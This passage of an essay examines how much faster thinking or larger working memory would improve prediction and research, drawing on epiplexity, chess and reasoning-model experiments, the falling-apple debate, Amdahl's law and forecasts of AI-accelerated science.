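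A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short secret string of binary digits, the seed, into a long stream of binary digits that look random. Suppose the seed has 40 digits, and a forecaster knows the program and has seen the first 100 digits of the stream. Almost certainly only one seed fits those 100 digits, so they determine all the later ones. But there are about 1.1 trillion possible seeds. A computer that tests a million a second needs nearly 13 days to try them all, and until it finds the right one, the best forecast for each digit is 50%, which scores 1 bit. A computer a million times faster finds the seed in about a second and then scores 0 on every later digit. If the seed had 128 digits, the faster computer would need around 10¹⁹ years.

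The standard theory of information, which Claude Shannon published in 1948, gives the stream the same 40 bits of information however much computing power the observer has. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose measures that depend on it. For an observer who can spend only a limited time T on calculation, they look for the program P that runs within that time and minimizes

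length of P in bits + average of −log₂ (probability that P gives to the data)

The length of the best program is the data's "epiplexity", the amount of structure that this observer can extract. The other term, the time-bounded entropy, is the part that still looks random to the observer. It is the logarithmic score of the best forecast the observer can compute. With more computing power, bits usually move from apparent randomness to learned structure, although Finzi and colleagues describe an exception.

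The benefit of more computing depends on the data. In one experiment, language models were trained to predict the result of 48 steps of a cellular automaton, a row of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. The three rules tested were about equally short. Under rule 15, the models soon made nearly perfect predictions, so more computing could add little. Under rule 30, they made no progress at all. They kept improving with more computing only under rule 54.

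A second experiment separated the effects of limited computation and missing evidence. Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for four steps on a row of 32 cells, hid some of the starting cells, and asked a model to predict the outcome. With h cells hidden, the model behaved as if it were testing all 2^h possible starting rows and discarding those that did not fit the part of the outcome it had seen. The computing it needed grew exponentially with h. Its loss fell to h bits and no further, because the hidden cells were unknown. If the pattern continued, a computer a million times faster could handle about 20 more hidden cells, but one bit of uncertainty would remain for each.

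Readers of detective stories are in a similar position. Finzi and colleagues quote Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who observed that a model able to predict the culprit's name must have worked it out from the clues. The novelist didn't have to work it out, because the novelist chose the murderer first.

Mathematics is the purest case of this, since the axioms settle whether a theorem is true before anyone proves it. In May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős, as 张 reported in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026). Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, called it real conceptual progress because the AI had introduced some small new abstractions instead of relying on brute search. The ideas it combined were already in the mathematical literature, so a mathematician who had bet on the conjecture had access to the useful information but had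 not combined it.

It is harder to say whether human affairs hold much information of this kind. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the idea to markets. Prices may come from a partly deterministic mechanism, but an investor with limited computing power has to discover it from the prices. A risk model can therefore learn from the output of a financial crisis simulator, even though a person who already had the simulator's code might learn almost nothing from it. The argument shows that more computation could help an investor, but not how much. More computation seems to have helped very little in the Fragile Families Challenge, where elaborate methods hardly improved on a regression with four variables.

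### Chess with more and less time

Board games are good for measuring the value of thinking time because both players can see the whole position and waiting reveals nothing new. The Elo scale is the usual measure of players' strength. A 100-point lead means an expected score of 64%, and a 200-point lead means 76%.

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver and colleagues tested the neural network of Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero with and without search. When it chose moves at first sight, the network had a rating of 3,055, a little below the program that beat the European champion in 2015. With a few seconds of search per move, it reached 5,185, more than 1,400 points above the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. The network's knowledge was the same in both tests, so the entire difference came from thinking.

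Such gains shrink as the thinking time grows. People who test chess programs commonly find that doubling the time adds about 100 Elo points in very fast games and perhaps half that in slow ones. A millionfold speed-up is 20 doublings, so even at 50 points each it would add 1,000 points. *Doubling of time control*, a discussion on a computer-chess forum, includes a dispute over what the shrinking gains mean. Draws become more common when both sides have longer to think, which pulls their ratings together. One contributor argued that a move chosen after an hour is still clearly much better than one chosen after a second, and attributed the shrinking gains to a flaw in the Elo model. Both explanations may be right. Chess is probably a draw with perfect play, so two programs close to perfection will draw however much their moves differ in quality, just as two forecasters near the limit of prediction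 get almost the same score.

Having to hurry hurts human chess players surprisingly little. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* examined a top grandmaster who played about six other grandmasters at once, so he had little time to look ahead in each game. His results were only slightly worse than in ordinary tournaments, which the paper interpreted as a sign that expert skill rests mainly on recognizing familiar patterns. Psychologists who give more weight to looking ahead point out that grandmasters make more and larger errors in rapid games than in slow ones.

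*The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* used blitz games, in which each player has five minutes, less than 5% of the usual time. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' overall ratings. This means that players rank in nearly the same order at both speeds, but it doesn't measure how much each would gain from a slower clock. The best blitz players would still tend to be the best at slow chess even if extra time made every player much stronger.

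*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) comes closer to measuring that gain. It used positions from online games in which each player had three minutes in total. Computers have solved these positions completely, so blunders could be identified with certainty. In equally difficult positions, players blundered less when they had more time left, and the strongest players benefited most in relative terms. But the difficulty of the position predicted blunders far better than either the time left or the player's skill. The value of time also depends on the kind of position. In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022), less skilled players had more trouble with short-term tactics than with long-term strategy, especially when they had to choose quickly.

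In these studies, players who spent longer on a move blundered more often. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) found the same when it compared 106,391 moves with the choices of a strong chess program. Players departed from the program's choice less often when they had more time left on the clock, but more often on the moves they had thought about longest. This is probably because people think longest when they don't know what to do. Comparing quick answers with slow ones, in chess or in forecasting, can therefore make thinking look harmful unless the comparison allows for this.

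### Longer deliberation in people and AI models

In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people to estimate facts such as the share of the world's airports that are in the United States, then asked them to guess again without new information. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. Averaging in a second guess made immediately improved accuracy about a tenth as much as averaging in another person's guess. When the second guess came three weeks later, it helped about a third as much as another person's.

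A simple model explains why this has a limit. Part of the error in each guess is random and differs from one guess to the next, while the rest comes from beliefs that the person brings to every guess. Averaging n guesses gives

expected squared error = shared part + random part ÷ n

If the two parts of the error are equal, a second guess removes a quarter of the total and a million guesses remove half, leaving only the shared error. The three-week result suggests that people can reduce the shared error somewhat by returning to a question in a different frame of mind. For a mind sped up a millionfold, the three-week gap would take about two seconds.

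In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), Mellers and colleagues found that people in real forecasting tournaments who deliberated longer over their forecasts tended to be more accurate. But those people may also have been more motivated or better informed, and some may have spent the extra time reading the news, so the result does not show how much the extra thinking itself helped.

Experimenters can control an AI model's thinking much more tightly. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and an experimenter can lengthen or shorten this reasoning while leaving the question and the model's knowledge unchanged. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues extended the reasoning of a moderate-sized model by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. The model often went back and corrected a mistake, and its accuracy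 on a set of hard competition mathematics problems rose from 50% to 57%. The gains levelled off after about six extensions, and adding more could make the model repeat itself in a loop.

Another way to use more computing power is to let a model attempt a question many times. In 2024 OpenAI reported that o1, its first reasoning model, solved 74% of the problems from the same mathematics contest with one attempt each. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised this to 83%, and using a trained scorer to rank 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. Current models do much better with a single attempt, but a mind still benefits from extra attempts only if it can recognize the good answers. Unlike a proof, which can be checked as soon as it is written, a forecast can't be checked until the event happens.

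Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks on which several leading models of the time became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. Some were simple counting questions padded with irrelevant numbers, which distracted Anthropic's Claude models more as they reasoned for longer. In another task, models estimated students' grades from facts about their habits. With little reasoning, the models sensibly relied mostly on hours of study. With more, some shifted weight to plausible but less informative cues, such as sleep and stress. Showing the models a few examples with the true grades largely corrected this.

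*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 sets of instructions on four models answering real forecasting questions, and later tried further instructions on models that included o1. Most instructions made almost no difference. Reminding a model to consider base rates (how often similar events have happened in the past) helped slightly, while telling it to reason by Bayes' rule often made its forecasts clearly worse. The experiment changed the kind of reasoning rather than the time available. The results are consistent with the idea that a model has already used most of what it knows about a question, and that a longer chain of steps gives it more chances to go wrong.

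The value of extra reasoning probably also depends on what the model has taken in. A model that has misunderstood a text can reread it and find what it missed, but one that has misread a picture may just keep reasoning from its mistake.

### Could a vast mind find general relativity in a falling apple?

In his short story *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. The theory would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics", but the superintelligence would be directly considering it. It might even guess the theory from a single frame, if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

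The story supports the claim with an analogy. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker, spelling out about 4.2 million binary digits at one per second. Humanity studies them for ten years before the next batch arrives, and eventually works out the physics of the senders' universe. The senders think so slowly that very little time passes for them while this happens. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used the evidence of his senses extremely inefficiently.

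Yudkowsky accepts that one bit of evidence cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the probability that remains on other hypotheses, so a theory that starts with a probability of 1 in 2^k needs at least about k bits of relevant evidence before it becomes likely. This limit alone doesn't refute his claim, because an uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, with 24 bits of colour per pixel, has about 7.4 million bits, and the equations of general relativity might take only a few thousand to write down. His ideal reasoner would use Solomonoff induction, a method that no real machine can carry out in full. It considers every hypothesis a computer could express, gives the simpler ones more probability at the start, and updates them all on the evidence.

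The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, objects that the value of the frames depends on which bits they contain. The first few frames are very informative, but each later one mostly repeats the earlier ones. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the shift in its markings suggests a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame shows that its speed is changing. At 30 frames a second, an apple that starts from rest falls about two centimetres over the three frames, and the mind can calculate one acceleration from its three positions. It would need a fourth frame to test whether that acceleration is constant, and it cannot tell how long a frame lasts or how large a pixel is in metres.

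Nothing in those frames suggests that masses attract each other. In empty space, the gravity between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would move each of them just over a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error, which doesn't affect the argument.) A webcam pixel that covers a millimetre is hundreds of thousands of times too coarse to show this movement, and a light breeze pushes on an apple with billions of times more force. On video, two falling apples do not approach each other, which looks like evidence against Newton's theory. To explain the fall by Newtonian gravity, the mind must assume an object outside the picture that is some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in it. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground attracts things, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship.

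General relativity is further out of reach. Near the Earth's surface its predictions differ from Newton's by roughly one part in a billion, so over a fall of two centimetres the difference is smaller than an atom. The classic evidence came from astronomy. Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds a century (about a hundredth of a degree) more than Newton's theory predicts, and the Sun bends passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds. titotal also tricked readers by illustrating the article with computer-generated pictures of an apple and some grass. The programs that drew them used neither theory of gravity, so anyone who deduced general relativity from the pictures would have been wrong about what produced them.

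Defenders of the claim reply that a mind used to curved geometry might find Einstein's equations about as simple as Newton's, so it would have no reason to treat Newton's as the default. They add that the apple reflects light, and a theory of light leads towards relativity. titotal answers that three colour channels are not a spectrum, and that Einstein could see relativity as the simpler account only because he already had well-tested laws of electromagnetism to reconcile with it. An ideal reasoner's hypothesis about the video would also have to include the camera, the planet and the apple as well as the law of gravity, and describing those may take far more bits than the law does. That favours hypotheses with odd physics and a simple explanation of where the pictures come from.

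Much of the dispute comes from two readings of "invent". titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the frames would make Newton's theory highly probable and Einstein's reasonably so, and titotal's critique of that claim succeeds. Yudkowsky's wording also allows a weaker claim, that Einstein's theory would be somewhere on the mind's list of hypotheses. This is plausible for a mind with enough computing power, since the mathematician Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry decades before Einstein needed it. But a rule of constant acceleration, Newton's theory and Einstein's all give the same forecast for the next frame, so adding Einstein's to the list would not measurably improve the log score.

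Einstein's case gives some support to both sides. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that Einstein had too little data to reach general relativity by generalizing from observations, and could not have deduced it because nobody had yet proposed the necessary premises. Thinking therefore contributed a great deal. But Einstein was drawing on centuries of experiments, which had established the laws of electromagnetism and shown precisely that heavy and light objects fall alike. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, concludes that large language models could carry out the deductions but are structurally incapable of the leap to new premises. One historical case is weak evidence for such a general claim about these models.

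Some researchers are now testing this directly. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model only on knowledge from before 1911 to see whether it could rediscover general relativity. 张 describes an attempt by an independent researcher who trained a model only on texts from before 1900. When told about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, an idea close to the photon. It mostly failed, even after the researcher gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a falling lift. Another group's model, with a cut-off of 1930, could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, so later knowledge had leaked into its training data. Researchers would need to rule out such leaks before trusting a success. A failure is also weak evidence about much more capable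 models, because the models in these tests are trained on such limited text.

Mullainathan and colleagues gave a different model the orbits of many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits but produced a different, incorrect law for each system. The data were ample and relevant, and one short formula would have covered every system, so the model failed because of how it generalized. More computing might fix that in a better-designed learner.

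After a decade of thinking, the humans in Yudkowsky's story, who include brilliant physicists, still have two rival theories of the first message. One is that it shows objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other is that it is the output of a cellular automaton. The first 128 bits of the second message, which take a little over two minutes to arrive, are enough to settle the question.

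## How much does a fast mind lose by waiting for the world?

A mind running a million times faster than ours would wait four subjective years for the two minutes of new data in Yudkowsky's story. Instruments, other people and events would run no faster than before, so the extra speed helps less the more a task depends on them.

Amdahl's law, a formula that computer engineers use to estimate how much a faster component speeds up a whole system, makes this exact. If waiting takes up a share w of the original time and everything else runs s times faster, then

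overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and on 10 of them the researcher can only wait for results. If thinking becomes ten times faster, the other 90 days shrink to 9 and the project takes 19 days, which is 5.3 times faster. Even if thinking took no time, the 10 days of waiting would remain, so the project could never go more than ten times faster.

| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking 1,000,000 times faster |
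|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 909 | 9,901 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |

To finish a year-long project even half a million times sooner, the faster mind could wait for only about half a minute in total.

A fast mind still finishes sooner than a slow one, or at worst at the same time. If the 10 days of waiting are ten one-day tests, and each test needs nine days of human thought first, a person can run about 36 tests a year and a fast mind 365. A forecaster with a deadline would get ten times as many chances to check an idea and change it, which is a large gain but far less than a millionfold one.

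### A fast mind with slow tools

In 2011 Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and brain-like hardware, asked readers to imagine being an electronic copy of a human cortex that runs a million times faster than the original. To this mind, an ordinary gigahertz computer would seem to take a thousand steps a second instead of a billion. The mind would need 60 million frames a second to see smooth motion, and no graphics chip could draw them that fast, so Cannell puts it in a dark room with a text terminal. Compiling even a simple program, which takes about half a minute, would feel like a year. Designing a new processor or simulating how a protein folds would be hopeless.

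Abstract work needs much less from the computer. Cannell's mind could master mathematics, philosophy or history by reading. If it wrote one book per subjective year, it could finish one every 30 seconds of outside time, or about a million a year, though human readers would still read at their usual speed.

Some of Cannell's readers objected that hardware able to run such a mind would also make ordinary computers much faster. The mind could also divide a large project among many machines and work on one part while the others compiled. Both would shorten the waits, but a calculation whose steps must be done in order would still be limited by the chip's speed.

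The essayist Gwern Branwen examines a similar case in *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, using a room from the cartoon *Dragon Ball Z*. Its door opens once a day, and time inside runs 365 times faster, so a year passes between openings. A researcher has to bring everything the year's work will need. A broken hard drive or an unsent email can hold up the work until the door opens again, and no outsider is there to point out mistakes. Gwern's rule is "the more concrete a field, the less the benefit". A mathematician could work in the room, and a biologist could read papers there, but even combining the results of published studies often means writing to their authors for missing figures. Programmers who came out with a year's worth of improvements would still have to test them in the real world.

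An emulated mind would be much less restricted. It could use the internet, although a page that loads in one second would seem to take six minutes at 365 times human speed, and eleven and a half days at a million times. It could do something else while it waited, it would not age, and it could slow itself down when it had nothing to do. Gwern suspects that people who doubt the value of speed are picturing the sealed room. The room does have one advantage over an emulation, because it also speeds up everything inside it, including wine, machinery and laboratory animals. Ten years of a monkey's ageing would take ten days of outside time in the room, while an emulation would have to wait the full ten years.

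A fast mind can work on other questions while it waits for a result, but the result won't arrive any sooner. A forecaster with thousands of open questions might lose little thinking time to waiting, though any question that depended on a month-long test would still take at least a month to answer.

### How much the senses would supply

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, compared how much information people take in with how much they act on. An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. Each character of English carries about one bit, because the preceding text makes it easy to guess, so the typist handles about 10 bits a second. The rate was about 12 bits a second for memorizing a scrambled Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded, 10 for professional play of the video game StarCraft, and 28 to 45 for reading. Sensory input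 is about 100 million times greater than the typist's rate. The six million colour-sensing cells in one eye can each transmit about 270 bits a second, or 1.6 billion bits (1.6 gigabits) in total. Zheng and Meister use a round figure of one gigabit for the comparison.

If a mind ran a million times faster with the same eyes, its input would fall from a billion bits per subjective second to 1,000. That is still 100 times the rate at which people act on information, but most of those bits would repeat what the mind had already seen, because almost nothing in view changes in a millionth of a second. A video camera that takes 30 frames a second would deliver a new frame every nine subjective hours.

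Zheng and Meister add that our surroundings usually change so slowly that people need the full 10 bits a second only in the worst situations. If useful information arrived at 10 bits per outside second, the fast mind would get one useful bit every 28 subjective hours. That estimate may be too pessimistic, because the 10-bit rate describes people and not the world. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains the rate as how much uncertainty a person can remove each second about the outcome of a given task, with a natural body and a fixed set of possible actions. A different mind might use details that people ignore. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates.

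The fast mind could, however, read stored text almost without a pause. At eight bits a character, a gigabit connection would deliver 125 characters per subjective second, roughly three times the speed of the quickest readers in Zheng and Meister's survey. But each day's news would take 2,700 subjective years to arrive.

### Can thought replace experiments?

In *Thinkism* (2008), published on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that old records are not enough. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that a mind can solve any problem by thinking cleverly enough. His main examples were cancer and ageing. He argued that nobody can work out how a cell ages by reading all the existing papers, because the necessary data don't exist yet, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Similarly, he argued that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's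 would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. A computer can run a simulated cell as fast as its hardware allows, but researchers must still check the simulation against real cells, which live at their own pace. Kelly accepted that a superhuman AI would speed up science, but rejected the idea that discoveries would pour out within days.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, takes a middle position in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei lists five things that can limit the returns to intelligence in the same way: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects these to limit intelligence a lot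 at first, then less as intelligent systems find ways around them, for example by inventing laboratory methods that replace animal experiments.

For biology, Amodei guesses that millions of AI systems, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person, could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that they could achieve 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones and some will fail the first time. By Amdahl's law, if almost unlimited thinking made research ten times faster, about 10% of present research time could not be shortened. His best evidence that a shortage of thinking often holds biology back is the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Scientists had known about the bacterial immune system behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could be used for general gene editing.

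Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It*. They grant that waiting would become the main bottleneck for a fast civilization, but argue that it would then work on reducing the wait. It could find the answer in old observations, train on simulations, or look for a quicker test. It could also run many rough tests at once instead of a slow series of careful ones, or build something that works whichever of its theories is true.

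Running tests in parallel can save a lot of time. Suppose one of 1,024 samples contains a slow-growing bacterium, and a culture takes a month to show it. A researcher could test a mixture of half the samples, wait a month, and repeat the process with whichever half contains the bacterium, finding the infected sample in ten months. Alternatively, the researcher could number the samples from 0 to 1,023 in binary and prepare ten mixtures at once, one for each binary digit, each containing the samples that have a 1 in that position. After one month, reading each positive result as a 1 and each negative result as a 0 gives the number of the infected sample. This works only because the researcher can specify all ten tests in advance. When the choice of each test depends on the previous result, the tests have to run in order.

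The historical examples in the supplement are less conclusive. The Human Genome Project finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year plan, after new methods and equipment let it map most of the genome in the last two years. Better methods sped up the mapping greatly, but the project as a whole ran only about 15% faster than planned. The eclipse observations of 1919 came almost four years after Einstein's theory of gravity (the supplement says eight). Yudkowsky and Soares argue that good reasoners did not need them, since the theory already explained the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. They are probably right, but Einstein did not have to wait for evidence of the anomaly because astronomers had already spent more than a century making the telescope observations needed to establish it.

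How much a mind can skip depends on how well it already predicts. If it gives probability p to one of two possible results of an experiment, and its probabilities are accurate, then on average the result will teach it

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

The result of a yes-or-no experiment provides one bit of information on average when the mind gives each outcome a 50% chance, but only 0.29 bits when it is 95% confident in one outcome. A mind that can predict most experiments with 95% confidence therefore loses little by skipping them. But it must first wait for some results to check that its 95% forecasts come true 95% of the time.

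### Companies with faster researchers

AI research is a useful case for estimating how much waiting remains, because most of its experiments run on computers. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) contains interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewer asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee at their company, with the same skills but thinking 30 times faster, which would multiply the company's mental work by 900. Computing power for experiments would grow only as fast as it had in recent years. The researchers estimated how long one of their own past projects would have taken at that company, and how much faster the whole field would move.

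| Researcher | Speed-up of a past project | Progress of the field |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 10 years' worth in 4 to 5 years |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 5 years' worth in 18 months |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, perhaps much more | 60 years' worth in 3 years |
| 4 | 10 times | 10 years' worth in 3 to 4 years |
| 5 | No estimate | 10 years' worth in 1 to 2 years |

Forethought summarizes the answers as an overall speed-up of between 2 and 20 times. If we treat 900 times as much work as a 900-fold increase in thinking speed, Amdahl's law implies that between 5% and 50% of the time is unavoidable waiting. Most of the researchers said the main bottleneck was the time and computing power that experiments need. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting to run. Another said that in robotics and fusion, data from the physical world would arrive extremely slowly compared with the thinking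 available, and suggested using the extra thought to build laboratories that give quicker feedback.

The researchers disagreed about how much more better thinking could get out of a fixed supply of computing. They estimated gains of between 10% and a factor of five from designing experiments better, and between 5% and a factor of 100 from choosing better which work to do first. Small experiments need little computing and are limited more by the time it takes to write their code, so fast programmers could run many more of them. But some methods work only at large scale. One researcher gave the example of training on human feedback, which improved OpenAI's GPT-3 but might have done nothing for the smaller GPT-2. The researchers also disagreed about whether the bottleneck gets worse over time. Researcher 4 expected the first three years' worth of progress to come ten times faster and ten years'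 worth only about three times faster, while Researcher 5 expected a larger speed-up over the longer period.

The five interviewees came from the interviewers' own professional networks, so the sample is small and unrepresentative. Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. None of them had worked in such a company, so their estimates are informed guesses.

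Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland approach the question from the other direction in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), which compares three imaginary companies. NormalCorp has 4,000 researchers and a year to work. SlowCorp has 800 researchers, none better than today's median, and only a week. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 researchers, all as good as the world's best, and 50 years. The number of chips varies so that each company can do the same total amount of computing. Greenblatt thinks NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. They argue that if losing that much labour and time is so damaging, gaining as much should speed up research at least ten times. Greenblatt's best guess is 20 times.

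Amdahl's law suggests that speeding up thought helps less than slowing it down hurts. If 10% of a project is waiting, thinking 50 times more slowly makes the project take 45 times as long, but thinking 50 times faster makes it only 8.5 times quicker. Greenblatt and Lifland discuss a similar objection based on wheat, in which a farm with a hundredth of its usual water loses most of its crop, while one with a hundred times as much gains little. They reply that AI researchers have already coped with a more than ten-million-fold increase in computing since 2012, so today's balance of labour and computing is probably not special. They add that aliens who think 50 times more slowly than we do could make the same objection about becoming as fast as humans, and would be wrong.

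The reply works against anyone who assumes that the returns to speed happen to run out at the human level, but it doesn't show that they continue far beyond it. With the figures above, waiting would take up only about 0.2% of the aliens' time, so Amdahl's law would correctly predict a large gain for them from reaching human speed and a smaller one for us from the next step. The disagreement is about how much of today's research time is unavoidable waiting, and Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that anyone can be confident about this without experiments that vary the amount of labour.

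A critic of the comparison adds that a research company suddenly given a week instead of a year would flounder, but one that had always worked under that constraint would have organized itself around it. SlowCorp's failure may therefore come partly from the sudden change, which makes it a poorer guide to what AutomatedCorp would gain.

### Which fields need the most from outside

Fields differ greatly in how much new evidence they need and in how long it takes to arrive.

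| Field | What the mind waits for | Outside time | Subjective time at a millionfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Nothing | None | None |
| Software | A program to compile | 30 seconds | 1 year |
| Cell biology | Cells to grow | 1 week | 19,000 years |
| Medicine | Clinical trials of a drug | 7 years | 7 million years |
| Politics | The next election | 4 years | 4 million years |

A fast mind loses least by waiting for the world in mathematics. The AI proofs of 2026, such as the one that disproved Erdős's conjecture, needed no observations. In physics, it can lose very little or a great deal. It can draw consequences from known laws as fast as it can think, but, as Amodei notes, particle physicists already have more theories than they can tell apart with their accelerators.

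The seven-year figure for medicine comes from *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* (Teslo, 2026), which also reports that trials cost more than a billion dollars per drug. If the research before the trials takes as long as the trials do, eliminating it would only halve the total time. Teslo also points out that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell for decades while scientific tools improved enormously, although the decline seems to have eased recently. In *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, Pearlman (2026) compares drug candidates designed with AI to sports cars queuing at a slow toll booth. In *AI is not yet driving drug development*, Primack and Rychlewski (September 2026) judged that results had yet to match the rhetoric.

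More effective drugs could shorten clinical trials. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and it takes a large study to detect a small benefit. As a rule, a trial of a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months. But a treatment meant to prevent disease over 20 years still takes 20 years to test, unless researchers find an earlier sign that reliably predicts the result.

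Politics comes last, even though its waits can be shorter, because nobody can run the events early or in parallel. A laboratory can test a thousand compounds at once, but a country holds only one national election at a time. Better tools don't remove human obstacles either. Teslo gives the example of housing, which has become more expensive despite decades of better building technology because new construction depends on political will. Someone forecasting an election four years away can study every past result and poll, but many facts that will decide it, such as who will stand and what will happen to prices, don't exist yet. For most of the four million subjective years before the vote, a fast mind would have no new reason to change its forecast.

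## What would a larger working memory add?

A fast mind can weigh no more considerations at once than we can, however long it spends thinking about an election. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* cites abundant evidence that people can hold only about three or four simple visual items in working memory. A forecaster already weighing prices, the polls and a candidate's health may lose track of one of them when a war breaks out abroad.

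This limit affects prediction mainly through mental simulation, in which a person imagines a situation and changes it step by step to see where it leads. The psychologist Gary Klein studied how firefighters, nurses, pilots and other experienced people make decisions. In *Sources of Power*, he reports that their simulations typically had no more than three causal factors and six steps, which he attributes to limited working memory. People can handle more by treating a familiar sequence of steps as one, writing things down or drawing diagrams, but they still struggle when a problem has many parts that affect one another.

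*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* retells Klein's example of an economist who forecast what would happen when Poland moved from socialism to a market economy. The economist used three factors (inflation, unemployment and the rate of foreign exchange) and a few steps, and the forecast was fairly accurate. Less expert forecasters could name only inflation and unemployment, built no simulation, and relied mostly on their political leanings. The economist's main error was to expect the government to close unproductive plants as ruthlessly as it had promised, but the government was more cautious.

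The article suggests that adding the government's caution as a fourth factor might have made the simulation considerably more accurate. But the economist would first have had to doubt the government's promise, and a larger working memory would not by itself have raised that doubt. The comparison with the other forecasters doesn't isolate working memory either, because they knew less about economics and also considered fewer factors. Collins (2019) reviews the book in *Gary Klein's Sources of Power* and finds it hard to take one successful simulation seriously when so many economic forecasts of this kind have failed. He also points out that Klein's evidence comes from interviews and observation, not experiments.

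### Simulating one thing at a time

Experiments suggest that the limit on simulation can be even tighter. In *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination*, the psychologists Halely Balaban and Tomer Ullman report nine experiments with 313 people. Participants watched an animated ball bounce until it vanished, then judged when it would have hit the ground. They did well with one ball and badly with two. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination* (2025), offering people money for correct answers made little difference, but they did much better when both balls stayed visible. A model that moves the imagined balls one after the other matched their behaviour better than one that moves them together.

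A faster mind could probably do this task without a larger working memory. If it ran a million times faster, it would have the equivalent of days to work out the path of one ball, write down the answer and turn to the other. Two balls that might collide would be harder, because it would have to keep going back and forth between them.

People also avoid the limit by leaving most of a scene out of the simulation. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer model of how they might do this. To predict where a ball will land after falling through a set of obstacles, the model starts with only the ball and the floor. It moves the ball a little, checks the path ahead, adds any obstacle the ball is about to hit, and gradually drops from memory the obstacles the ball has passed. It predicted well while representing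 only a few of the objects. In a related maze task, people had to move a mouse over hidden walls to reveal them. The model's choice of walls correlated with theirs at 0.88 in one experiment and 0.95 in another, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for a rival model that calculates which walls would be most useful to represent.

In both tasks, objects affected each other only at close range, and in most versions the person could look back at the scene. In an economy, a central bank's decision can affect a shipyard a thousand kilometres away, and a person can't find that connection just by looking. A larger working memory should therefore help more with economies than with falling balls. Chen and colleagues also compared strategies under different assumed penalties for using memory and computation. When the penalty was low for memory and high for computation, the best strategy was to include every object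 from the start. A mind with a larger working memory could do the same, and would not have to guess in advance what mattered.

### When the fourth factor matters

A mind with ten times our working memory could notice many more relationships between factors, but it would also have more of them to check. Three factors form 3 pairs that might interact, while 30 factors form 435. If each factor can take two values, three factors have 8 possible combinations and 30 have about a billion.

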